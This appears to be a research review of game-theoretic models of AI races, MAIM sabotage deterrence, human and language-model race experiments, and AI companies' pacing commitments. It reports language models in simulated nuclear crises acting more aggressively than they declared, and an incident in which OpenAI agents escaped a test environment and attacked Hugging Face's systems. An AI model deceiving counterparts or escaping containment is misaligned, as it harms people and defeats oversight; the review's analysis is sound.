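The frontrunner has a smaller *q*, so it is willing to pause at a lower *C*. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, these formulas give the following ranges for *C*:

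| Lead (frontrunner's chance if both choose alike) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the frontrunner pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50%) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 (73%) | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 (88%) | below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

For two equal states, a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but racing also remains an equilibrium until the ratio reaches 8.9. Doubling *σ* lowers these thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to secure victory. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9. If one state has a clear lead, the uncertainty about which equilibrium will occur disappears, though the frontrunner can end up pausing alone.

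The paper presents this as a case for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. But in the model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50% chance of supremacy, with no risk of catastrophe. The thresholds therefore show when states would prefer a perfectly careful race to a reckless one. The model would need separate payoffs to represent a ban that stopped both states from building superintelligence.

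The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. These show growing concern, but they don't show whether any government's *C* is near 1.6.

### When the state that is behind takes the gamble

A state that waits can also learn to use a technology more safely. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that learn over time and decide in each period whether to deploy their technology. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster is worth −1 to both states, winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is their enmity.

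In a simplified case, suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, there is a 10% chance of disaster, a 40% chance that it wins and a 50% chance that nothing happens and it loses anyway. With enmity at 0.6, deploying is worth −0.4 and waiting −0.6, so it deploys. With enmity at 0.15, deploying is worth about −0.18 and waiting −0.15, so it waits. If its technology is poor and its chance of winning is only 5%, it waits even with enmity at 0.6, because deploying is then worth −0.61.

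The dangerous laggard is therefore both hostile and fairly capable. If it catches up, it may become more cautious, because it can then deploy an equally powerful technology that it understands better. A tie can then be safer than a gap, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that close races were the most reckless, in a model where teams choose a safety level once and can't learn by waiting. At lower enmity, the laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* doesn't deploy until it catches up, and in that case the tie is more dangerous.

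Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example with low enmity, the laggard holds back only if deploying the most powerful version it can build has at least a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Research that lowers the risk to just below 17% leads the laggard to deploy, which raises the total danger. Further improvements reduce the danger again, so a small advance in safety may be worse than none, but a large one helps.

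### Deploying first at a loss

The leader may gamble as well. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares the leader's payoff, described earlier, with that of the follower, which gets

*S* · *π* · *V* − (1 − *π*) · *D*

Here *V* is the value of the technology, *π* the chance that it works as intended, *S* the runner-up's share and *D* the cost of a catastrophe. Both states suffer the catastrophe whichever of them deploys, so *D* cancels out in the comparison. If the leader invests *I*, leading is better than following when *V* is above

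*I* / ((1 − 2 · *S*) · *π*)

But deploying is profitable only when *V* is above

(*I* + (1 − *π*) · *D*) / ((1 − *S*) · *π*)

The paper calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*. A state in this region expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if its rival deploys first.

Suppose *I* is 1, *D* is 20, *π* is 80% and the runner-up gets nothing. The suicide region then runs from 1.25 to 6.25. The table shows the payoffs if *V* is 4, both now and after the states have spent twice as long on safety research. In the model, the extra research raises *π* to 96%.

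| | Deploys first | Comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Now | −1.8 | −4.0 |
| After twice as much safety research | 2.0 | −0.8 |

Even the state that comes second after waiting does better than the winner does now. The states may still be unable to wait, because neither can bind itself to do so. Suppose *π* stays at 80% while *V* grows over time. If both states plan to deploy once it becomes profitable, at *V* = 6.25, the first to deploy breaks even and the other loses 4. Each would rather deploy slightly earlier, at a small loss, than risk losing 4. Its rival expects this and wants to deploy earlier still. This continues until *V* = 1.25, where a state loses 4 whether it deploys first or second.

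If *D* doubles, the upper end of the region rises from 6.25 to 11.25 and the lower end stays the same. The paper concludes that a worse catastrophe only widens the range in which the states deploy at a loss, and does not deter them. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds back can expect to survive, so a worse war is a stronger reason not to strike.

This conclusion depends on each state being sure that the other will eventually deploy. Suppose instead that *V* is 4 and each state must decide once and for all whether to deploy or abandon the project. If both abandon it, each gets 0, which is better than deploying alone. If both deploy, each has an even chance of being first and expects −2.9, which is better than coming second. The game is then a stag hunt, as in the RAND model with a high *c*. A state should abandon the project if it sees at least a 38% chance that its rival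 will too. Doubling *D* lowers that figure to 16%, so the size of the catastrophe does matter between states that could give the technology up.

Fear of a catastrophe can also speed up deployment if each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. In the example, leading is worth 2.2 more than following. If a state believes its own system has an 80% chance of working as intended and its rival's only 70%, the difference rises to 4.2. A larger *D* would raise it further.

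Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. If the runner-up gets a quarter of the value, the lower end of the suicide region doubles to 2.5, and if the two share equally, neither gains by going first. Observing a rival's progress has mixed effects. A leader that can see its rival is years behind has time for safety work, but a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy has a reason to rush out an unsafe system.

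### The fear of being struck first

A laggard that cannot deploy in time may try to stop the leader instead. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* illustrates the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack* with a householder who takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot first because he expects the other to shoot in self-defence.

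Suppose two states can attack each other, and A's payoffs are:

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −30 |
| A strikes | −10 | −20 |

State A does not want to strike a peaceful rival, but it should strike if it thinks State B is more than 50% likely to do so. B reasons the same way, so A may strike simply because it thinks B is afraid of A. If being struck while waiting means a loss of 60 instead of 30, the threshold falls to 20%. Weapons that can survive an attack make both sides safer because they reduce the advantage of going first.

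Jason Ross Arnold applies this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A state close to superintelligence may attack first if it expects its rival to attack its project. The comparison with Schelling's case is imperfect because striking first in the table weakens the rival's blow, whereas destroying a data centre leaves intact the hackers or missiles that the rival would use to retaliate. A first strike on an AI project therefore makes more sense for avoiding losing the race than for preventing an attack.

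### Sabotage in place of an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to restrain states, an idea it calls *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. States watch each other's most advanced AI projects, and if one makes a bid for dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with cyberattacks and, in the extreme, use missiles. If each state expects this, it has less reason to make the bid, even without a binding agreement.

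Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on stopping a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas mutually assured destruction deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to a state and attempting it costs 20 whether or not it succeeds. Sabotage then deters the attempt only if it works at least 80% of the time. If the attempt costs 5, sabotage has to work at least 95% of the time.

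On this basis, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe this objection in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and reply that the threat of sabotage would still be useful, because it would push a determined state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the state pressed on despite warnings, it would also reveal its intentions. But on the numbers above, protection would have to be expensive to change the state's decision. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that sabotage would slow AI progress for a while but not stop it permanently.

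### Seeing the project

States can sabotage a bid for dominance only if they can recognise it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they can, because advanced AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily, and most laboratories have weak security against spies. Arnold had argued a month earlier that chips and buildings can be poor measures of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. A state might miss a better algorithm, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a race to superintelligence.

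False alarms are more dangerous when sabotage does less harm to the state that carries it out. In Patell and Guest's example, a threatened state attacked if it saw more than a 20% chance of abuse, because an attack would lower its payoff by 10 and domination would lower it by 50. If sabotage lowered its payoff by only 2, the threshold would fall to 4%. The threat of sabotage would then be more believable, but weaker evidence would be enough to trigger an attack.

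Suppose 5% of large new AI projects are bids for dominance, and a state's intelligence service flags 60% of these and 20% of the harmless ones. Only 14% of the flagged projects are then real bids. That is below the 20% threshold for war but high enough to justify sabotage, and about six out of seven attacks would hit harmless projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would cause conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but in an ordinary race a false alarm may lead a state only to speed up its own work, while under MAIM it leads to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose systems to verify chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. These would reduce errors but require cooperation from the inspected states, so the more stable versions of MAIM would need much of the agreement that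 the basic version does not require.

### Knowing the red line

For a threat to work, the rival also has to know what to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest as the main red line an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research and development fully autonomously. They think this is the most plausible way for a state to turn a few months' lead into dominance, and also a plausible way to lose control of the technology.

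David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if the time turned out to be shorter. Neither side can check in advance how long a recursion would take. A state that needed three months to confirm a recursion and prepare an attack could stop one that took a year but not one that took two weeks.

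Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining what would count, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. However, everyone would notice a national blackout, but a laboratory could hand over its research to AI one task at a time, and outsiders might not know when humans had stopped making any of the decisions. By Schelling's standard for tacit limits, "no autonomous research" is a sharp rule only for people who can see inside the laboratory.

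### Limiting the reply

Because even a justified attack can start a war, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend an *escalation ladder*, in which states begin with mild interference and signal what would lead them to escalate. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt that MAIM would work, point out that the victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can stop a project even if no one identifies the saboteur. That is true, but a victim that cannot identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong state.

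States may also lose their milder options for stopping a rival. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This reverses Schelling's remedy by deliberately keeping both sides vulnerable. It also conflicts with ordinary security, since defences against thieves and terrorists may also keep out a rival's saboteurs. States with weak AI programmes have even fewer options, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country such as Russia might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

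Some US proposals would work against MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Announcing such penalties could keep a reply to sabotage well short of war, and would also make sabotage less attractive. If sanctions raised the attacker's loss from 2 to 12 in the earlier example, a rival would attack only if it saw more than a 24% chance of a real bid for dominance. It would then leave every flagged project alone, including the 14% that were real bids.

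## How people and language models play race games

In most of the models so far, players work out their best choice and expect their rivals to do the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people played such a race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of strangers run rival companies competing for "technological supremacy". The players saw each other's progress and past moves, but could not talk or make binding promises.

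### A race for £2

In each round, both players choose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earns more in that round, for example 2.4 points when a safe rival earns 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players share the prize.

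The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who played unsafe in half of the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser keeps the points from each round, however many unsafe moves they made, and one player's setback does not harm the other.

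Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Two players who always choose the safe move can expect to earn £1.18 each. The table shows what two players who always choose the unsafe move can expect to earn, and how often people chose the unsafe move from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
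|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.22 | 64% |
| 60% | £0.54 | 56% |
| 90% | £0.14 | 56% |

Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, the comparison they had planned. The 10% group played unsafe more often, but they added that group months later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, they could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

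Even at the 90% risk setting, an unsafe move can raise a player's expected score. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a player who is also always safe earns 59 points. A single unsafe move raises the expected total to about 99, because a half-step lead wins the whole prize and the risk of a setback is only 10%. If the rival answers with one unsafe move, the two finish level and the first player can expect only 54, so staying safe is better against a rival who watches and retaliates.

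Players tended to retaliate. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Part of this may be because some pairs took more risks overall. In an analysis that gives each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the figure is 1.3 to 1.8, depending on the player's own last move. That may be too low, since early retaliation can raise a pair's general level.

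Despite the paper's title, the experiment gives little support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In the simplest analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. In a more complicated analysis, players who were behind were more likely to play unsafe, but only if their own last move was safe. If they had just played unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after finding nothing in their planned comparisons.

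### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People played unsafe 56% of the time.

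The next table shows how the unsafe share changed with the maximum risk. The first row gives the prediction of an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. The figures for each language model come from only ten races per risk level.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
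| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, while the two GPT models barely changed their play. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the theory. It was unsafe on almost every move when the risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%, so its average of 33% doesn't describe its play at either level.

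GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but the rival's last move mattered much less in predicting its choices. That move accounted for 48% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted people's choices, and only 7% in the model for GPT-5.4-nano. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51%, close to that for people, although it played unsafe much less often than they did.

People also varied more than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because the human sample was 340 different people, while each model was in effect one player repeating the game.

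With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84%. These figures do not establish whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompt. If everyone plays safe, each player earns 1 point a round in a pair but loses 0.2 in a group of five. Each player also gets 20 points of the prize in a five-way tie, instead of 50 in a two-way tie.

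It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but sensible-looking moves do not prove that a model understood the game.

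### What talking adds

Domingos and Han's players might have been more careful if they could have talked to each other. Researchers have studied the effect of communication for decades in other *social dilemmas*, games in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates. The race is a social dilemma at a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, but not at 10%.

In *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Sally (1995) reviewed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and concluded that pure self-interest usually fails to explain how people play. Talking before the game raised cooperation more than any other single method.

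In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (*d* = 1.01). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who can communicate is more cooperative than 84% of those who cannot. The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (*d* = 1.21, or 89%) than for written messages (*d* = 0.46, or 68%). The effect of communication was also stronger in larger groups. Whether people communicated before or during a repeated game made no clear difference.

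*Institutions and Cooperation*, a newer meta-analysis by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, compares communication with other features of these games and finds that communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) raised cooperation the most. Cooperation had no clear association with whether the players were in equal positions, which is mildly encouraging for a race between a leader and a laggard.

Meeting in person may help partly because people can judge whom they are dealing with. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed about 74% of this, or 41 points, to players recognising how cooperative the other was and acting accordingly. In the terms of the earlier models, talking revealed the other player's type. A published pledge offers few of the cues that reveal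 type, so it would probably help less than a meeting. But experienced negotiators may be better than experimental subjects at hiding their type.

### When words and actions differ

A promise is useful only if the rival believes it, which depends partly on whether the speaker has kept earlier promises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tracked this in 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both sides declared their intentions and then chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to nuclear war. Each side saw the other's declaration and action only on the next turn, so declarations could build a reputation but could not help them coordinate on the current turn.

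| | Action matched declaration | Went further | Did less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |

These rates depend heavily on the scale. Payne gave all-out conventional war a score of 100 and strategic nuclear war 1,000, and counted an action as a match if it was within 50 points of the declaration. Declaring limited sanctions and then launching air strikes could therefore count as a match, while most one-step differences between nuclear options counted as mismatches.

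This may partly explain why Claude's actions matched its declarations 84% of the time at scores below 200 but only 27% of the time between 200 and 500. In nearly all the mismatches in the higher range, Claude acted more aggressively than it had declared. Sorting the turns by action makes that result more likely, because an unusually aggressive action tends to exceed what the model declared.

Rival models detected mismatches between declarations and actions but did not always identify the reasons for them. They rated Claude's and GPT-5.2's declarations "highly credible" about half the time, and Gemini's only 21% of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's overshooting to "poor self-calibration", although Claude described it as deliberate in its own explanations.

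Rivals also came to discount threats, sometimes at the wrong moment. In one game, GPT-5.2 declared a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. On the next turn, it both declared and chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Before seeing the new declaration, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to follow through. A simulated accident then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Such accidents could happen on any turn with a nuclear-level action, and the rival was never told that the escalation was unintended.

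A better reputation for carrying out threats did not make them much more effective. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. The rate was 27% for GPT-5.2, which often did less than it threatened, and 29% for Claude, which followed through more reliably. Claude made only 34 threats and there were no human players for comparison, so this is weak evidence about how governments would respond.

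### From players to boards and governments

Players in Domingos and Han's experiment could earn at most £7. Larger sums might not make people play more as the theory predicts. Sally found that money affected cooperation in the opposite direction to what self-interest predicts, and Jin and colleagues found no association between payment and cooperation. But no laboratory can put a company or a country at risk. Domingos and Han's players also risked only their own earnings, so their choices cannot show how people behave when a disaster would harm both sides.

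The game lasted minutes, and the players were anonymous strangers. Company boards and governments have months to decide, advisers to consult and rivals they will face again. They may therefore retaliate less hastily and find it easier to build trust. They also decide in groups, and teams of two bid less than individuals in the dollar auction. But shareholders and voters may punish them for falling behind.

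Comparisons between conditions are therefore more likely to carry over to real AI races than the raw percentages are. The 56% rate of unsafe choices is almost no guide to how often an AI company would cut corners. The finding that talking in person works better than writing is more likely to hold for executives, because it has appeared across many experiments.

The wording of the task can affect how language models play more than the game itself does. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, which may have encouraged models to declare one action and take another. Each model played both leaders, so this description is unlikely to explain the differences between models. One scenario also included a warning that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation".

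These results are most relevant where language models advise the people in charge. Payne notes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring such uses. A model's advice might depend on how someone described the decision-maker to it. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking of six levels, the share of unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

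## How far the models fit competition between AI companies

Unlike the strangers in those experiments, the heads of the leading American AI companies talk to each other in public and in private. When Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress on 12 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed versions of the idea within hours, as Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Models without a communication channel therefore do not describe these companies. How well the other models fit depends on what the companies stand to win, how they respond to each other, and what they can see and enforce.

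### What second place is worth

In several of the models the runner-up gets almost nothing, but so far the AI market has not worked like that. Anthropic started from zero in 2021 and was still losing money in mid-2025, yet investors valued it at $61 billion. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that its annualised revenue grew from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as winning the AI race. Two months later, in November 2026, it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A latecomer could therefore attract billions while behind and then overtake the leaders.

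This evidence covers only today's market. Karpf notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion, and its share price may partly reflect a bet that one or two companies will eventually take most of it. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a small lead could become a large one and second place could be worth much less. A company that expects this has a reason to race now, even if second place currently pays well.

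The leading US companies are also often only a few months apart, according to Amodei, whom Mathur quotes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Companies this close race most recklessly in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but they find it easiest to slow down together in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where they can see and respond to each other's moves.

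Some large investors would profit from a rival's victory. Microsoft has its own superintelligence team but also owns about 27% of OpenAI and shares its revenue until 2030, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. If money were all that mattered, a 27% stake in the winner would lower Microsoft's enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model from 1 to 0.73. A leader with such a stake in its closest rival would choose a safety level 37% higher, unless it was already fully safe. But this would not lower the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic unless they owned shares in each other.

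### Commitments and the cost of undoing them

The companies' largest visible commitments are their data centres. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Such spending puts pressure on a company to earn money, but the theory of commitment suggests that it does not bind the company to train its next model at full speed.

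Safety policies are easier to undo. Several developers have published frameworks naming capabilities that they would consider intolerably dangerous without sufficient safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends these "if-then commitments" as early versions that companies should test and revise often. Frequent revision is a sensible way to learn about a new risk, but it also means that rivals cannot rely on the commitments staying the same.

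Some company policies also cover what happens if a rival is reckless. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework says the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, and it must publicly announce any relaxation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause that year. These clauses resemble the conditional commitment "we hold back if you do", but each company judges for itself what its rival has done. One careless release could therefore lower standards at several companies, although the announcement would give outsiders some warning.

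A company also judges when it has reached its own thresholds. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood.

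Anthropic has since taken more tangible steps. Mathur reports that it postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It will also try out a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it to improve later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). These steps differ in how firmly they bind the company:

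| Step | What it would cost to reverse |
|---|---|
| Buying chips | some money, since the owner can rent out or resell them |
| Adopting a safety policy | some reputation |
| Moving staff to safety work | little |
| Delaying a training run | the lost weeks are gone, but the company can go at full speed afterwards |
| Admitting outside evaluators | embarrassment, since outsiders would notice if they left |
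| Publishing internal measurements | impossible for past figures, though the company can stop publishing new ones |

Anthropic can't recover the six weeks it lost to the delay, so the delay is weaker evidence of its intentions than the size of the loss suggests. A company that hoped to persuade its rivals to slow down and then overtake them might also accept a six-week delay. But the delay was immediately useful whatever the rivals did, because Anthropic spent the time protecting its models from theft and improving their alignment.

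### When one company reacts to another

OpenAI declared a "code red" in late 2025 after Google launched its Gemini 3 model. Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025) reports that Anthropic had felt no need for one, partly because it concentrates on business customers. OpenAI's response shows that a rival's release can change a company's priorities, but it does not establish that OpenAI tested its next model less.

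Companies that serve different customers have less reason to fear each other, but they may also find it harder to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a mutual slowdown is attractive partly because it stops the rival's progress from reducing a firm's profits. If that harm is halved in their worked case, the annual danger at which pacing becomes better than racing rises from 5% to 7.5%.

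Reactions can also improve safety. After Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, Outlook India reports. Musk replied "Dario is right" without naming any policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how recruitment can spread good practices. Anthropic asks new employees who joined because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in the strategy he describes, but OpenAI's promise about evaluators is public and followed Anthropic's closely.

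Examples of a company slowing down because a rival had are harder to find. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives that as its reason. OpenAI's pause followed an accident in July 2026, when about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI later said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Amodei attributes Anthropic's later delay to a higher safety standard and denies that any incident caused it.

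Evidence that companies are speeding up does not prove they are reacting to rivals. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and thought that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. OpenAI also reported a steep acceleration in 2026 but attributed it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

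Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and it attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. By the end of November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Rivalry may be one reason all three companies invest so much, but better research tools would speed them up even without it.

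### What rivals can see

A company can see its rivals' released models but not the stronger ones they use internally. In 2024, for example, Anthropic announced a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus and then did not release it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes two conflicting reports about the model. Bloomberg wrote that it was behind schedule and that the big laboratories were disappointed with their largest training runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that it had performed well and that Anthropic was using it to improve a smaller model. A rival could have concluded that Anthropic was struggling or that it was hiding a success, depending on which report the rival believed.

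The same uncertainty affects estimates of speed. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models can argue that progress has not accelerated, apart from one jump. Adding the latest internal models raises the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. In the pacing model, a company's secret acceleration becomes visible only when it releases the first model built at the faster pace. Companies that use their best models to build the next ones may gain a lot before then.

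Outside evaluators can shorten this lag. For METR's study, for example, Anthropic let METR interview its researchers and see test scores for unreleased models, but then removed much of the detail from the published version. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could teach other developers to go faster. So rivals learned how fast Anthropic was moving but not exactly why. Knowing the speed is roughly enough for a company to match a slowdown, and sharing it gives away less than the full publication that removes the lead in Gan's model.

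Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a separate project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, because they would examine training as well as finished models. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

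AI companies can learn little about a rival's training by spying from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with nuclear testing. The 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. From outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same as one that is answering users' questions. A pause is just as hard to detect. Without Amodei's announcement, rivals might have noticed Anthropic's delay only when its next model came out late, and they could have mistaken it for a technical problem.

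### Talking without promising

The companies have had many opportunities to talk. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Amodei both spoke favourably of a pause if every competitor joined. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to slow automated AI development. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that the three companies had been discussing safety privately for weeks when Amodei's September essay appeared, and that they were working on an industry standards body.

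On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony but did not sign, as the Hindustan Times reports.

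The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* describes a similar set of voluntary promises from 2023, which also carried no punishment. The new accord now has deadlines. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim for a board review of their compliance by the end of January 2027.

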